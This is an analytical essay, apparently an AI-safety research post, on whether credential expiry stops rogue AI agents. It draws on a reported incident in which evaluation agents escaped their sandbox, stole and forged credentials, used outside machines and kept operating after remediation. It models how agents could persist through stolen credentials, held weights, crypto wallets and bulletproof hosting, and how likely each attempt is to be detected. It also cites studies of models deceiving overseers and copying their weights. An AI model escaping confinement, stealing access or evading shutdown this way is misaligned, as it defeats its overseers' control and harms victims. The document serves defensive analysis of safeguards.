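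OpenAI supplied the computing power for the models, but the agents found other machines to run code on. One source was a customer of Modal, which rents out computing power. Modal's chief technology officer said the customer had left a service open that let anyone on the internet run code (quoted in Willison, 2026). This use of outside machines partly contradicts Hyperdimensional's description of the agents as making no attempt to get other computing power, although running a program on such a machine takes far less computing power than running a large AI model there.

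Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attackers worked from many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running programs. The campaign continued after individual sandboxes ended. This is a small example of agents getting past a time limit on their resources, but only for machines they could easily replace. They did not have to replace their access to a model, because OpenAI kept supplying it.

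Hugging Face ended the agents' access to its systems, closed the flaws they had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines, and cancelled and replaced the credentials they had reached. OpenAI later deactivated the model, encrypted it and stopped its researchers from using it, according to The Decoder.

A large share of the agents on the message board stopped early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. The cause matters because a time limit on each run would be a form of expiry that the agents failed to get around. But the runs that stopped came from two batches that had started at different times, so separate limits of the same length would not have ended them together. A shared deadline or a decision to stop the evaluation would fit the timing better.

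### How long stolen access lasts

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack to distinguish several meanings of an AI system "going rogue". AI systems have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of confinement. Sourbut describes full escape as still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have said that their models hacked real systems during testing.

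An agent that has broken into a system can often obtain more credentials, but it may still depend on its developer for the model and on the victim not noticing. An agent that had fully escaped would have to keep replacing any access its victims took back, without a developer paying for the model.

How long the agent could do this depends heavily on how quickly owners respond. To estimate the effect, we can reuse the earlier formula for an agent that opens accounts one after another, replacing the account's term with the time until the owner cancels a stolen credential. The table assumes that the agent starts with one useful credential, steals others at random times, and stops when it has none left. As before, the rates are illustrative.

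| Time until the owner cancels a credential | One new credential every 5 days | One every 2 days | One every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.1 days | 1.3 days | 1.7 days |
| 3 days | 4.1 days | 7 days | 19 days |
| 10 days | 32 days | 295 days | 60 years |

In this model, stealing credentials five times as often extends the agent's expected life by less than 15 hours if owners respond within a day, but from a month to decades if they take ten days. An agent that could steal hundreds of useful credentials an hour would survive even a one-day response, provided it kept finding new victims.

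Response times vary a lot. Hugging Face found the intrusion within days, after the agents had spent a weekend moving through its systems. It has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Axios reports that OpenAI later found early signs that could have prompted it to act sooner. A small company that doesn't monitor its cloud account might not notice an intrusion until it receives the bill.

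Expiry matters most when owners don't notice thefts. If no owner ever noticed one but every stolen credential expired after three days, the agent would last as long as the table shows for a three-day response. Short credential lifetimes therefore protect inattentive owners, as long as the agent can't get the new credential the same way it got the old one. If owners usually respond within a day, a 30-day lifetime makes almost no difference.

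The table probably favors the agent too much in one respect, because it is based on owners canceling each credential separately. But Hugging Face also began replacing secrets beyond those it knew the agents had reached, as a precaution. An agent with 50 credentials from the same company could lose all of them in one afternoon and would then need access from somewhere else to continue.

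## Model weights, cryptocurrency and hosting that do not expire

An agent that relies on stolen credentials has to keep replacing them, so it would do better with resources that never expire. Premise 4 is that such resources exist. The usual examples are a copy of a model's weights, a cryptocurrency wallet and a server from a bulletproof hosting firm.

"Does not expire" can mean that a thing has no fixed term, that nobody can cancel it, or that it keeps working even if nobody pays for it or repairs it. A thing often has one of these properties without the others. For example, a provider can still cancel an API key whose expiry is set to "never", and every call made with the key costs money.

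| Holding | Does it have a fixed term? | Can anyone cancel it? | Does it need upkeep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a model's weights | No | No, although whoever controls the disk can delete that copy | Only storage |
| Machine that runs the weights | Yes, if rented | The host or owner can switch it off | Power, repairs and usually rent |
| Private key to a wallet | No | No | Only a safe copy |
| Bitcoin in the wallet | No | No | No |
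| Dollar-pegged tokens in the wallet | No | The issuer can freeze them | No |
| Bulletproof server | Yes, the paid period | The host, its suppliers or the police | Rent |

The weights, the private key and the bitcoin do well in every column, but they are a file, a number and an entry in a shared record, and none of them can run an agent. So Premise 4 is true of what an agent can store, but mostly false of what it has to keep using.

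### Model weights

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the company that released them can't take them back, and the downloaded copy keeps working even if the company retires its hosted version. An agent with its own weights is therefore unaffected by model retirements or expired model keys, but it needs a machine big enough to run the model.

Running the strongest open models takes a very large machine. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. According to Featherless, a company that sells access to open models, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The chips still have to hold all 2.8 trillion. The chip maker AMD says the file is about 1.56 terabytes and ran the model on eight of its MI355X chips.

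Older chips have less memory, so the model needs more of them. Spheron, which rents out computing power, says the model needs at least 32 Nvidia H100 chips in four machines. It also warns that a machine with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips can't load the model. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips for serving customers and has not published a minimum.

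Rental prices depend on the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, eight chips cost $576 a day and 32 cost $2,304. The agent pays this even when it is idle, such as while waiting for a reply to an email.

A hosted model is usually much cheaper for one agent, because many customers share the chips. GMI Cloud's *Which GPU Clouds Support Kimi K2 and the Latest Open-Source LLMs?* (2026) compares ways of using Kimi K2.6, a smaller Moonshot model. Running it privately takes eight H100 or H200 chips, while the cheapest hosting company charged $1.44 per million tokens. If each chip costs $3 an hour, private use costs $24 an hour, enough to buy 16.7 million hosted tokens. An agent that uses 500,000 tokens an hour would pay 72 cents an hour for the hosted model.

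Self-hosting makes more sense for a group of agents. If eight chips can serve 24 copies at once, each copy's share of the rent is $1 an hour. But all 24 depend on one machine, so they are likely to fail together. An agent could also run a smaller model on a much cheaper computer, although it would probably earn less with a weaker model.

An agent that owns its server doesn't pay rent, but it still has to pay for upkeep. If an eight-chip server and its cooling draw 15 kilowatts, electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $36 a day. The server also needs a building, an internet connection and somebody to replace failed parts. Qu and colleagues point to a platform called RentaHuman where agents can hire people for physical tasks, so an agent with money might be able to arrange a repair. But it would first have to buy the server, which costs far more than most agents are likely to have.

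Weights also become less useful over time, even though the file never changes. The model doesn't learn about new software or new ways of using a service unless someone trains it further or gives it the information. If newer models do the same work better or more cheaply, an agent that sells its work will earn less each year with old weights.

### Cryptocurrency wallets

A wallet's private key is a secret number that authorizes payments from the wallet. The key never expires, but an agent has to store it somewhere. If the only copy is on a rented disk and the host deletes the disk, the coins stay on the blockchain but nobody can spend them. Backups protect against this, although anyone who finds one can take the money.

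An agent may also share its wallet with someone who can empty it. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which all of an agent's copies use one wallet set up by the developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the funds. In another, each copy has its own wallet, which the developer can't empty, but the copy saves more slowly because it sends the developer part of anything it saves above a set amount. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear sooner than fully independent ones, so the first agents with wallets may not fully control their money.

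Most of an agent's bills are in dollars, so if it saves in bitcoin and the price halves, its savings will last half as long. Tokens pegged to the dollar avoid this problem, but their issuers can freeze them.

Tether, which issues the largest of these tokens, regularly freezes them. In April 2026, it froze $344 million at two addresses after the US government shared information about them, bringing its total to $4.4 billion, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). Over 12 months, Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses and froze more than $2.24 billion, according to EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a law firm's guide. Only 3.6% of blacklisted addresses have come off the list. Tether also destroyed more than half of the tokens it had frozen in 2025.

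The 12-month figures average about $460,000 per address. A few huge freezes raise that average, but it still suggests that an agent with $3,000 is not a typical target. Somebody has to identify an address before Tether can freeze it, so a freeze is a revocation rather than an expiry. An agent that nobody suspects could probably keep its tokens for years, but one that has stolen money or paid a sanctioned company runs a greater risk.

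An agent that has money can't always spend it where it needs to, because many sellers ask for a bank card or an identity check. Qu and colleagues therefore expect self-sovereign agents to rely on sellers that accept cryptocurrency. These already include some cloud providers and OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. Technology companies are also developing ways for software to make payments without a person approving each one. If more sellers adopt these, an agent that has only cryptocurrency will be able to replace more of what it loses.

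### Bulletproof hosting

Complaints alone rarely end the rental of a bulletproof server, but this protection has limits. In *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, a senior officer at the UK's National Crime Agency says only that such hosting "can appear resistant" to takedowns.

The hosting company Stark Industries Solutions survived one official action but suffered badly from another. The European Union sanctioned it on May 20, 2025, accusing it of supporting Russian cyberattacks and disinformation. The press had reported the plan 12 days earlier, and Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* says the company had begun moving its Russian network addresses to another firm in April. Nine days after the sanctions, its parent company announced that Stark's business had passed to a new brand, THE.Hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans. Recorded Future judged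 the sanctions "largely ineffective".

On May 18, 2026, Dutch investigators arrested two men and seized more than 800 servers. They allege that the Dutch company was used to evade the sanctions, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026). One of the men, whose company connected WorkTitans to the internet, told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that the transfer was not an attempt to evade sanctions and denied supporting cybercrime.

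The raid did much more damage to some customers than to the network. In a message published by KrebsOnSecurity, THE.Hosting told customers that it could not recover the data lost from their servers. The rest of the network kept running. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* reports that decoy computers that record attacks detected about 20 attacking addresses from the network on the day of the raid, and two days later they detected 32.

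By May 26, about a third of the address ranges that ELLIO had seen the network use over the previous 90 days had disappeared from the internet. None had returned under another network number. ELLIO concluded that the operation had shrunk but had not moved.

An agent on one of the seized servers would have lost its machine and its stored files at once. The hosting company's survival would have helped only if another copy of the agent had been running elsewhere, or if somebody had restarted it from a backup. So a bulletproof host's time in business is a poor guide to how long an agent renting from it will last.

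Media Land, a Russian host, is a better example of what happens to customers. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned it in November 2025. Two months later, Team Cymru's *MediaLand Isn't Dormant* found that its network was still hosting suspicious websites and searching the internet for vulnerable devices. In late April 2026, its operator disappeared from the criminal forums where he had advertised, around the time he was appealing a house arrest order in Moscow.

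Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) tracked 2,240 domains belonging to the operator's customers. In June, 1,439 of them (64%) were still active. Of these, 1,156 still used infrastructure that Intel 471 had linked to the operator. Most of the others had moved, most often to Cloudflare, a large mainstream internet company (84 domains).

Some of the 801 inactive domains would probably have closed anyway, because criminals often abandon websites, so the 36% loss is best read as an upper estimate of the harm from the operator's disappearance. That is still a large loss for a service sold on the promise of staying online. If an agent's server had the same 64% chance of surviving each two-month period, it would have about a 7% chance of lasting a year.

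Bulletproof hosts also depend on other companies, which may act on complaints that the hosts ignore. Media Land's operator used servers from 19 hosting providers for this service, and any of them could have stopped supplying him.

Customers who lose one host can often find another. Intel 471 reports that a former reseller for the operator appeared to start a similar service after the outage, charging $80 for one domain name. When the United States sanctioned another host, Aeza Group, in July 2025, an Aeza associate allegedly set up new companies and payment methods to keep it going. The United States and the United Kingdom sanctioned Aeza's British front company that November, according to Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land* (2025).

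One host sold this kind of recovery as a service. The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) quotes an offer from Virtualine to move a customer's server to an unconnected shell company and switch it back on if the police sent an official request about that customer. The FBI seized Virtualine's web address in October 2026. Martin (2026) reported in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* that prosecutors did not identify the operators or announce any charges at the time.

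Bulletproof hosting therefore makes some revocations less likely but does not prevent lapses. An agent that draws no complaints gains little from it, because an ordinary host will also keep such a customer if it pays on time, and is much less likely to have its servers seized by the police.

### How long savings last

Since most of what an agent uses needs upkeep, its life depends partly on its runway, which is its balance divided by its running cost. Qu and colleagues cite a reported cost of about $1 an hour for agents that use MiniMax M2.5, an inexpensive model, in some configurations. At that rate, an agent with $3,000 has a runway of 125 days:

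$3,000 ÷ $24 per day = 125 days

If the agent switches to running its own weights, which never expire, and rents eight chips for a total of $24 an hour, the same $3,000 lasts 125 hours, or just over five days. That is 96% less time than the money would have lasted without the switch.

Unlike passive shelf life, runway assumes that the agent renews everything and is limited only by money. Suppose the agent has $3,000 but its model key expires on day 30, so its passive shelf life is 30 days. If it replaces the key in time and nothing else goes wrong, it can continue until day 125. If it doesn't replace the key, it stops on day 30 with about $2,280 that it can no longer spend.

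Income makes the agent's money last longer. If the agent spends $24 a day and earns $16, it loses only $8 a day, so $3,000 lasts 375 days. Even without income, the agent could make the $3,000 last 500 days by running only six hours a day, if all its costs fell in proportion. However, a rented server usually costs the same when the agent is idle.

### Breaking even

An agent that earns as much as it spends has no financial deadline. Qu and colleagues express this as a break-even condition, which an agent has to meet to reach level 2, the economically self-sustained level in their scheme:

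E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. The costs on the right are for inference (running the model), outside tools, cloud computers and storage, transaction fees, and retrying failed attempts. Suppose an agent spends $100 on inference, $20 on tools, $30 on its server, $3 on fees and $15 on retries in one week. It needs to earn an average of at least $168 a week, or $1 an hour.

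An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money. If it spends $24 a day and has an equal chance each day of earning $48 or nothing, its balance is equally likely to rise or fall by $24. It breaks even on average, but a long enough run of bad days will eventually bring the balance to zero, however much the agent starts with, a result known as gambler's ruin.

A small surplus changes the result. If the chance of a good day is 55%, the agent earns an average of $26.40 a day. Its chance of ever running out of money is then:

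(0.45/0.55)ⁿ

where n is the number of days of costs that it has saved. The chance is 37% with five days' savings ($120), 13% with ten and about 2% with 20. The formula has the same form as the one for spare copies, (d/b)ⁿ, because each day's savings lets the agent survive one more loss.

Real income is probably less reliable than this. The formula assumes that one bad day doesn't make the next more likely, but an agent that sells all its work on one website could lose its entire income if the website closed its account. It would then have to find another source of income before its reserves ran out. Qu and colleagues recognize that an agent needs reserves to cover uneven income and failures.

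### What agents can earn

Agents have become much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work on a real freelance project is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best score was 2.5%, the figure Qu and colleagues cited. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

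This removes one of the main reasons Qu and colleagues gave for doubting that agents could support themselves. But profit also depends on how much each attempt costs and how much the client pays. Suppose a project pays $100 if the client accepts the work and nothing otherwise, and each attempt costs the agent $10. With a 2.5% success rate, the agent would lose an average of $7.50 per attempt, while with a 41.3% success rate it would make an average profit of $31.30.

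The benchmark supplies the agent's projects, but a freelancer has to find them. If the agent wins one in 20 jobs it applies for and each application costs $2, it spends $40 to find each job. Its total cost per job rises to $50, and it loses $8.70 per job on average despite doing good work. The agent could become profitable again by halving the cost of each application.

Other costs could also wipe out the profit. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved its score at a high effort setting, which generally uses more tokens on each project. Freelance websites charge fees, and some check identities. If thousands of agents can do the same work, competition between them will lower prices, perhaps to little more than the cost of running the model.

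The highest-scoring model is hosted, so an agent that switches to weights it can keep may earn less.

A few reports describe agents that earned money. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post in which Benavides said that his agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If the agent cost $1 an hour to run, the week would have cost $168 and left a profit of about $32. But the posts earned about ten cents each, so a writing cost of ten cents per post would have eliminated the profit. One week's earnings also don't show that the income would continue.

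Other agents have made money from cryptocurrency. The BBC described one of them, Truth Terminal, as a crypto millionaire. It is a chatbot with its own social media account and wallet. According to Qu and colleagues, most such agents depend on a single source of income, typically issuing "meme coins", whose value comes mainly from internet attention. This leaves them vulnerable if a platform changes its rules. A single windfall can still fund an agent for a very long time. At $24 a day, $1 million would last about 114 years, far longer than any of today's services are likely to stay the same.

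In tests, agents that had to start earning from scratch have done much worse. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' test earned nothing, and if they had paid for their own model calls, their starting money would have run out after about 54 hours. In Masumori and colleagues' study, the agents' first sale would have covered only eight hours of spending at their later daily budget.

*AI Agent Economics* (2026) describes experiments in an artificial economy where agents had limited resources and needed energy to keep operating. Without instructions to behave economically, they produced things of value, traded, negotiated over opportunities and gave each other temporary support. Such support, in the form of a loan, might keep an agent running until its next sale when its money runs out.

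These results show that agents can respond sensibly to scarcity, but the researchers provided the opportunities to produce and trade. In the real economy, an agent has to find something people will pay for and compete with other sellers. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how agents manage resources than about how much they could earn.

*Internalising the Identity Primitive* reports tests of a blockchain agent that has to pay for every cycle, in runs of 24 and 168 cycles. The program takes the money automatically. The agent does not yet decide what to buy, which the paper leaves to a later stage. The runs therefore test whether a system can make an agent's survival depend on its balance, not whether the agent can maintain that balance.

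Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximize its income could discover that crime might pay better than legal work, even if its developer had a harmless purpose. They think training a model to respect legal and ethical limits would make this less likely but would not rule it out. Illegal income could push an agent past the break-even point, but it would also give other people a reason to act against it. For example, an agent that earns $100 a day from fraud and saves it in Tether's tokens can fund itself for longer with each day's income, until someone reports the fraud and Tether freezes the wallet.

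## Whether the question reduces to resource acquisition capability

According to the argument, how long an agent lasts depends on its resource acquisition capability and not on any expiry date. This is true only if the capability is both necessary and sufficient for lasting a long time, so that agents without it always stop early and agents with it never do.

### Agents that last without acquiring anything

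Suppose a shop sets up an agent to sort its customers' emails. The agent's API key never expires, and the model provider and the hosting company both charge the shop's card automatically. The employee who built the agent then leaves. The agent can't open an account or earn money, but it keeps sorting emails until the card fails, the provider retires the model or somebody cancels a service it depends on.

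If that takes 400 days, the agent will have outlasted many far more skilled agents, since an agent with a 90% chance of renewing a 30-day key each time it expires lasts only 300 days on average.

Qu and colleagues call agents like the shop's "resource-dependent" because a human operator provides their computing power and tools. But a recurring card payment can keep paying for these long after the operator has stopped paying attention. Credentials can also keep working after their owners stop paying attention to them. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, one of its agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the public internet, still worked and allowed the holder to change files.

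A defender of the argument can reply that the shop's agent can run for a long time on its original resources, and that an agent needs skill to last longer than that. This is mostly right, but other people can also keep an agent running. When the card expires, an accountant may update the payment details without knowing what the charge is for. So an agent needs acquisition capability only if it has to outlast its original resources and nobody else is renewing them, even by accident.

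### Able to renew, but with no tendency to try

An agent may be able to get a new key but never try. Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. According to *SysAdmin* (2026), people would lose control of an AI system only if it had both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that someone must also deploy the system where it has the opportunity to do so. The UK AI Security Institute says that even a perfect score on RepliBench wouldn't show that a model would try to copy itself spontaneously.

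We can account for whether the agent tries to renew by multiplying the chance that it tries by the chance that it succeeds if it does. An agent that tries half the time and succeeds in 99% of its attempts renews with probability 0.495, so with 30-day keys it keeps access for about 59 days on average. A less skilled agent that always tries and succeeds 60% of the time keeps access for an average of 75 days.

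The agents that broke into Hugging Face varied in their willingness to continue. OpenAI says they rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. But Wijk and colleagues' *Brief independent investigation* describes one that refused to take part after concluding that another agent's activity was malicious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that earlier models had met the same sandbox obstacle and given up. Those models may have been unable to get past it or just less inclined to keep trying, and their behavior alone doesn't show which.

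An agent's situation can also produce the tendency. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents looked for access because they were stuck, which doesn't require assuming that they wanted to survive. An expired key could have a similar effect on an agent told to finish a job, because the agent would need a new key to continue.

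In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) found that capabilities and propensities together predict an AI model's behavior better than either does alone. They tested four propensities, including risk aversion and a willingness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. In their mathematical model, more capability always helps, but each task has a suitable range of propensities. The chance of success is highest in the middle of that range and about 50% at either edge.

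They did not test resource-seeking, but it may well work the same way. An agent with too little tendency to seek resources lets its key lapse, while one with too much may lose the access it has, like the agent in Bottleneck Labs' test that sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. *PropensityBench* (2025) does measure resource acquisition and self-duplication as tendencies, under the heading of self-proliferation.

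Tendency may matter less than this suggests. The UK institute, AISI, argues that independence from human oversight is useful for a wide range of goals, and that models can recognize this. It cites Anthropic experiments in which models behaved deceptively and tried to copy their weights elsewhere when training conflicted with their values. It concludes that the main barrier to models gaining independence may be a lack of capability rather than motivation. If so, most capable agents with a long-term goal would try to renew their keys, and skill would explain most of the difference between them.

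An operator can also give the agent the tendency by telling it to keep itself running, or try to remove the tendency by telling it to stop when its key expires. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that capability without propensity creates a risk "of a different order", because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. For an abandoned agent, though, only the instructions it received before its operator left matter.

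### Equal skill in a worse position

Skill isn't sufficient either, since among the four equally skilled agents, the one with a single key stopped on day 30 and the one with two keys carried on. Position includes more than spare keys. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, distinguish a system's capabilities from its affordances (the resources and opportunities around it) and its permissions (what it is authorized to do). Their examples include access to cloud account creation and credential management. A system without this access can't allocate itself more resources, even if it knows exactly how.

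Two copies of the same agent could therefore have very different options when their server is closing. A copy with a web browser and a company card can look for a new host as soon as it learns of the closure, while a copy that can reach only a model and a folder of documents can only write a note asking for help.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for future systems, which could persuade people to give them more access or get around the restrictions. OpenAI's agents did get around theirs: they started without internet access and obtained it through Artifactory, a service that OpenAI had let them use to install software. But their position also mattered, because in a sandbox with no connection to Artifactory, the same agents would have had to find another way out, and there might not have been one.

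### Access that has no substitute

An agent can keep running after its credential expires and still lose the access that made it dangerous. Suppose a company gives an agent a seven-day credential that lets it pay suppliers up to $10,000 a day. If the agent starts paying a fraudster, it can send at most $70,000 before the credential expires. It might then move to another server, open new accounts and run for years, but none of those accounts would let it spend the company's money.

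The open market has no substitute for a position inside a company's systems or for a closed model. OpenAI's main agents in July ran on a research model that the company never intended to release and locked away after the incident. An agent built on that model could not have regained access to it by opening accounts elsewhere, and at best could have continued on a different model. OpenAI ended access deliberately, but access that expired on a fixed date would have had the same effect on the agent.

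The damage an agent can do depends heavily on where it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the agent's access and permissions, and how critical the surrounding systems are, among the main influences on the risk. An agent that survives on a $10 server with a new email address may be much less dangerous than it was inside a bank.

Expiry limits harm in this way only if the harm takes time to build up. An agent can copy a customer database in an afternoon, and the copy doesn't expire. It can also use short-lived access to get longer-lasting access. OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11. By the next day they had collected database, messaging and cloud credentials from servers in four regions, so a seven-day term on the first credential would have made no difference.

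On July 13, the agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign credentials and forged administrator credentials with it. Once an agent has a signing key, the expiry of any one credential hardly matters, because the agent can make another until the owner replaces the key.

### What each attempt risks

Expiry can also expose an agent. An agent whose key never expires can stay quiet for years, but one whose key is about to lapse has to open an account, make a payment or find another credential, and somebody may notice. If each attempt carries a 5% chance of detection, the chance of at least one detection in n attempts is:

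1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 49% after 13 attempts, 51% after 14 and 90% after 45. An agent that makes one attempt per key reaches its 14th attempt after 14 months with 30-day keys, and after two weeks with one-day keys. Unlike FlipIt's drop-out thresholds, this also works on an agent that will use any amount of resources to get a new key.

Creating a new key in an existing account looks like normal customer activity, while submitting a forged passport is much more likely to be detected. Suppose an agent makes 13 routine renewals with a 0.1% chance of detection each and one forged application with a 30% chance. Its overall chance of detection is about 31%, and nearly all of that comes from the forgery. Making the agent renew more often would raise that chance very little unless the renewals also became harder to disguise.

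Agents may also differ in how likely they are to be detected. If one agent in 20 uses a method that is always detected and the rest use one that never is, 5% of first attempts are detected, as before. But after 14 attempts each, the share of agents detected is still 5%, not 51%.

Even when an attempt leaves a trace, the right people may not see it. OpenAI's agents left their first note on the improvised message board on May 12. An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know how significant that activity was. The agents had drawn attention only by overloading Artifactory until it crashed.

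Detection also doesn't always stop an agent. After the crash, OpenAI removed exposed credentials, blocked a route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). On July 8, the agents regained internet access and recreated the message board by a different method. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on July 19, two weeks after it opened the security incident.

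Suppose 5% of attempts trigger an alert, someone reads half of the alerts, and 40% of the alerts read lead to the agent being shut down. Each attempt then has a 1% chance (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4) of ending in a shutdown, and the cumulative chance doesn't pass 50% until the 69th attempt. With 30-day keys, 69 attempts take more than five and a half years.

Expiry adds least to the risk of detection when an agent is already busy. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Hugging Face reconstructed the attack and counted about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. If each action had independently carried a one in 25,000 chance of detection, the agents would have had about an even chance of going unnoticed. A few more actions to replace expired keys would hardly have changed the overall risk. Expiry is most likely to expose an agent that would otherwise do nothing unusual.

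### Counting position and stealth as capability

The best reply to these cases is that position, timing and stealth are part of acquisition capability. An agent that lets its only key lapse is bad at acquiring resources, and so is one that gets caught on its third attempt. A highly capable agent would get a second key before the first expired, leave a restrictive sandbox and make its purchases look ordinary.

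This reply has considerable merit. Reliability is part of the capability, and an agent that draws attention to itself isn't reliable. When Stix and colleagues describe how a society becomes vulnerable to losing control of AI, they count access that a system could obtain by itself as well as access it already has. OpenAI's agents used their skill to improve their position, so position and skill aren't completely separate.

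However, the reply changes the meaning of "capability". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it). Tests of whether an agent can open an account are meant to reveal its competence. If "capability" also covers having the right tools, acting in time and not getting caught, it is closer to performance over the agent's whole life, and a high test score no longer shows that the agent has capability in this broader sense.

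The broader the term becomes, the less the claim tells us:

| What "capability" covers | How researchers could measure it beforehand | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at getting accounts, money and machines | Success rates in trials | Equally skilled agents last for very different times |
| Skill, spare keys, savings, timing and stealth | Trials, plus a list of what the agent holds | Agents with equal scores last longer when issuers set longer terms |
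| Whatever keeps the agent supplied | They couldn't, except by seeing how long it lasts | Nothing |

The claim is false in its narrowest sense, as the example of the four equally skilled agents shows. In its broadest sense, it means that the agents that survive are the ones able to survive, which is true but doesn't help predict how long a particular agent will last.

Researchers could test the middle version by giving keys with different lifetimes to agents with equal scores. The rate models suggest that key lifetime would stop mattering only among agents with very high scores or many spare copies.

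Widening "capability" to include an agent's position also makes capability depend on credential expiry, because an agent with a key that lasts a year is in a better position than one with a key that lasts a day. A defender of the reduction then can't say that an agent's life depends on its capability "and not on any expiry date".

An agent's tendency to seek new credentials is harder to reduce to resource acquisition capability. An agent that obeys an instruction to stop when its key expires hasn't become worse at getting keys. Someone defending the reduction could restrict the claim to agents that try to keep going, which is reasonable if those are the ones that worry people, but the claim would then leave out how many agents try.

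### Expiry as a guarantee or as a filter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a safety case as an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. A company could argue in its safety case that an agent is guaranteed to stop by day 30 because its credentials expire then. Or it could claim only that expiry will stop many abandoned agents but leave the most capable ones running.

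To justify the guarantee, the company would have to show that something the agent needs will end by day 30, and that no automatic payment or helpful colleague will extend it. It would also have to show that the agent can't get a replacement in the meantime, including by creating a second credential or leaving behind a scheduled job. The claim about replacements could fail whenever the company moved the agent to a stronger model.

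Current evidence is too weak to show that a particular agent can't replicate and acquire resources on its own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, examined two 2025 studies of autonomous replication and found that their results conflicted. Neither showed an AI system replicating without help for a sustained period while acquiring resources and avoiding detection. The review describes a substantial gap between completing the separate tasks and replicating under realistic constraints. That gap may be a reason to think that most agents would fail.

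More useful evidence could come from tests like the one by Liu and colleagues, in which an automated process periodically scales down an agent's services to reclaim resources. The process runs regardless of what the agent has done, so it is more like a credential lapse than a deliberate shutdown. But even if an agent repeatedly failed such a test, the results would support only an estimate of the risk, since the agent might do better with more time or different tools.

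A guarantee about one particular power is much easier to justify. A hospital could give an agent access to patient records for 30 days and require a doctor to approve any extension. If the hospital is the only source of that access, and the agent can't use it to create other credentials or copy the records, then the time limit holds no matter how good the agent is at renting servers. The hospital would need to check its own systems, which is more realistic than proving what an AI agent can never do.

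A filter needs less proof, but it can look more effective than it is. Suppose there are 1,000 abandoned agents, 900 with a 20% chance of renewing each month and 100 with a 95% chance. After six renewals, about 74 are still running, almost certainly all from the capable 100. Expiry has removed 93% of the agents, but if the capable agents were causing nearly all the harm, monthly harm has fallen by only about 26%.

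To justify using expiry as a filter, a company would therefore need to know how much of the harm comes from agents that expiry stops. That share might be large, because a forgotten agent with access to a company's files can do damage without being clever, and forgotten agents probably far outnumber those skilled enough to get around expiry. Removing the forgotten agents also leaves investigators with fewer cases.

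The company would then need another safeguard against the remaining agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes defense in depth, which means using several independent safeguards so that if one fails, others may still work. If expiry stops 90% of agents and monitoring independently stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get through. But the skills that help an agent replace its keys may also help it avoid monitoring. If the same agents evade both safeguards, 10% get through, the same as with expiry alone.
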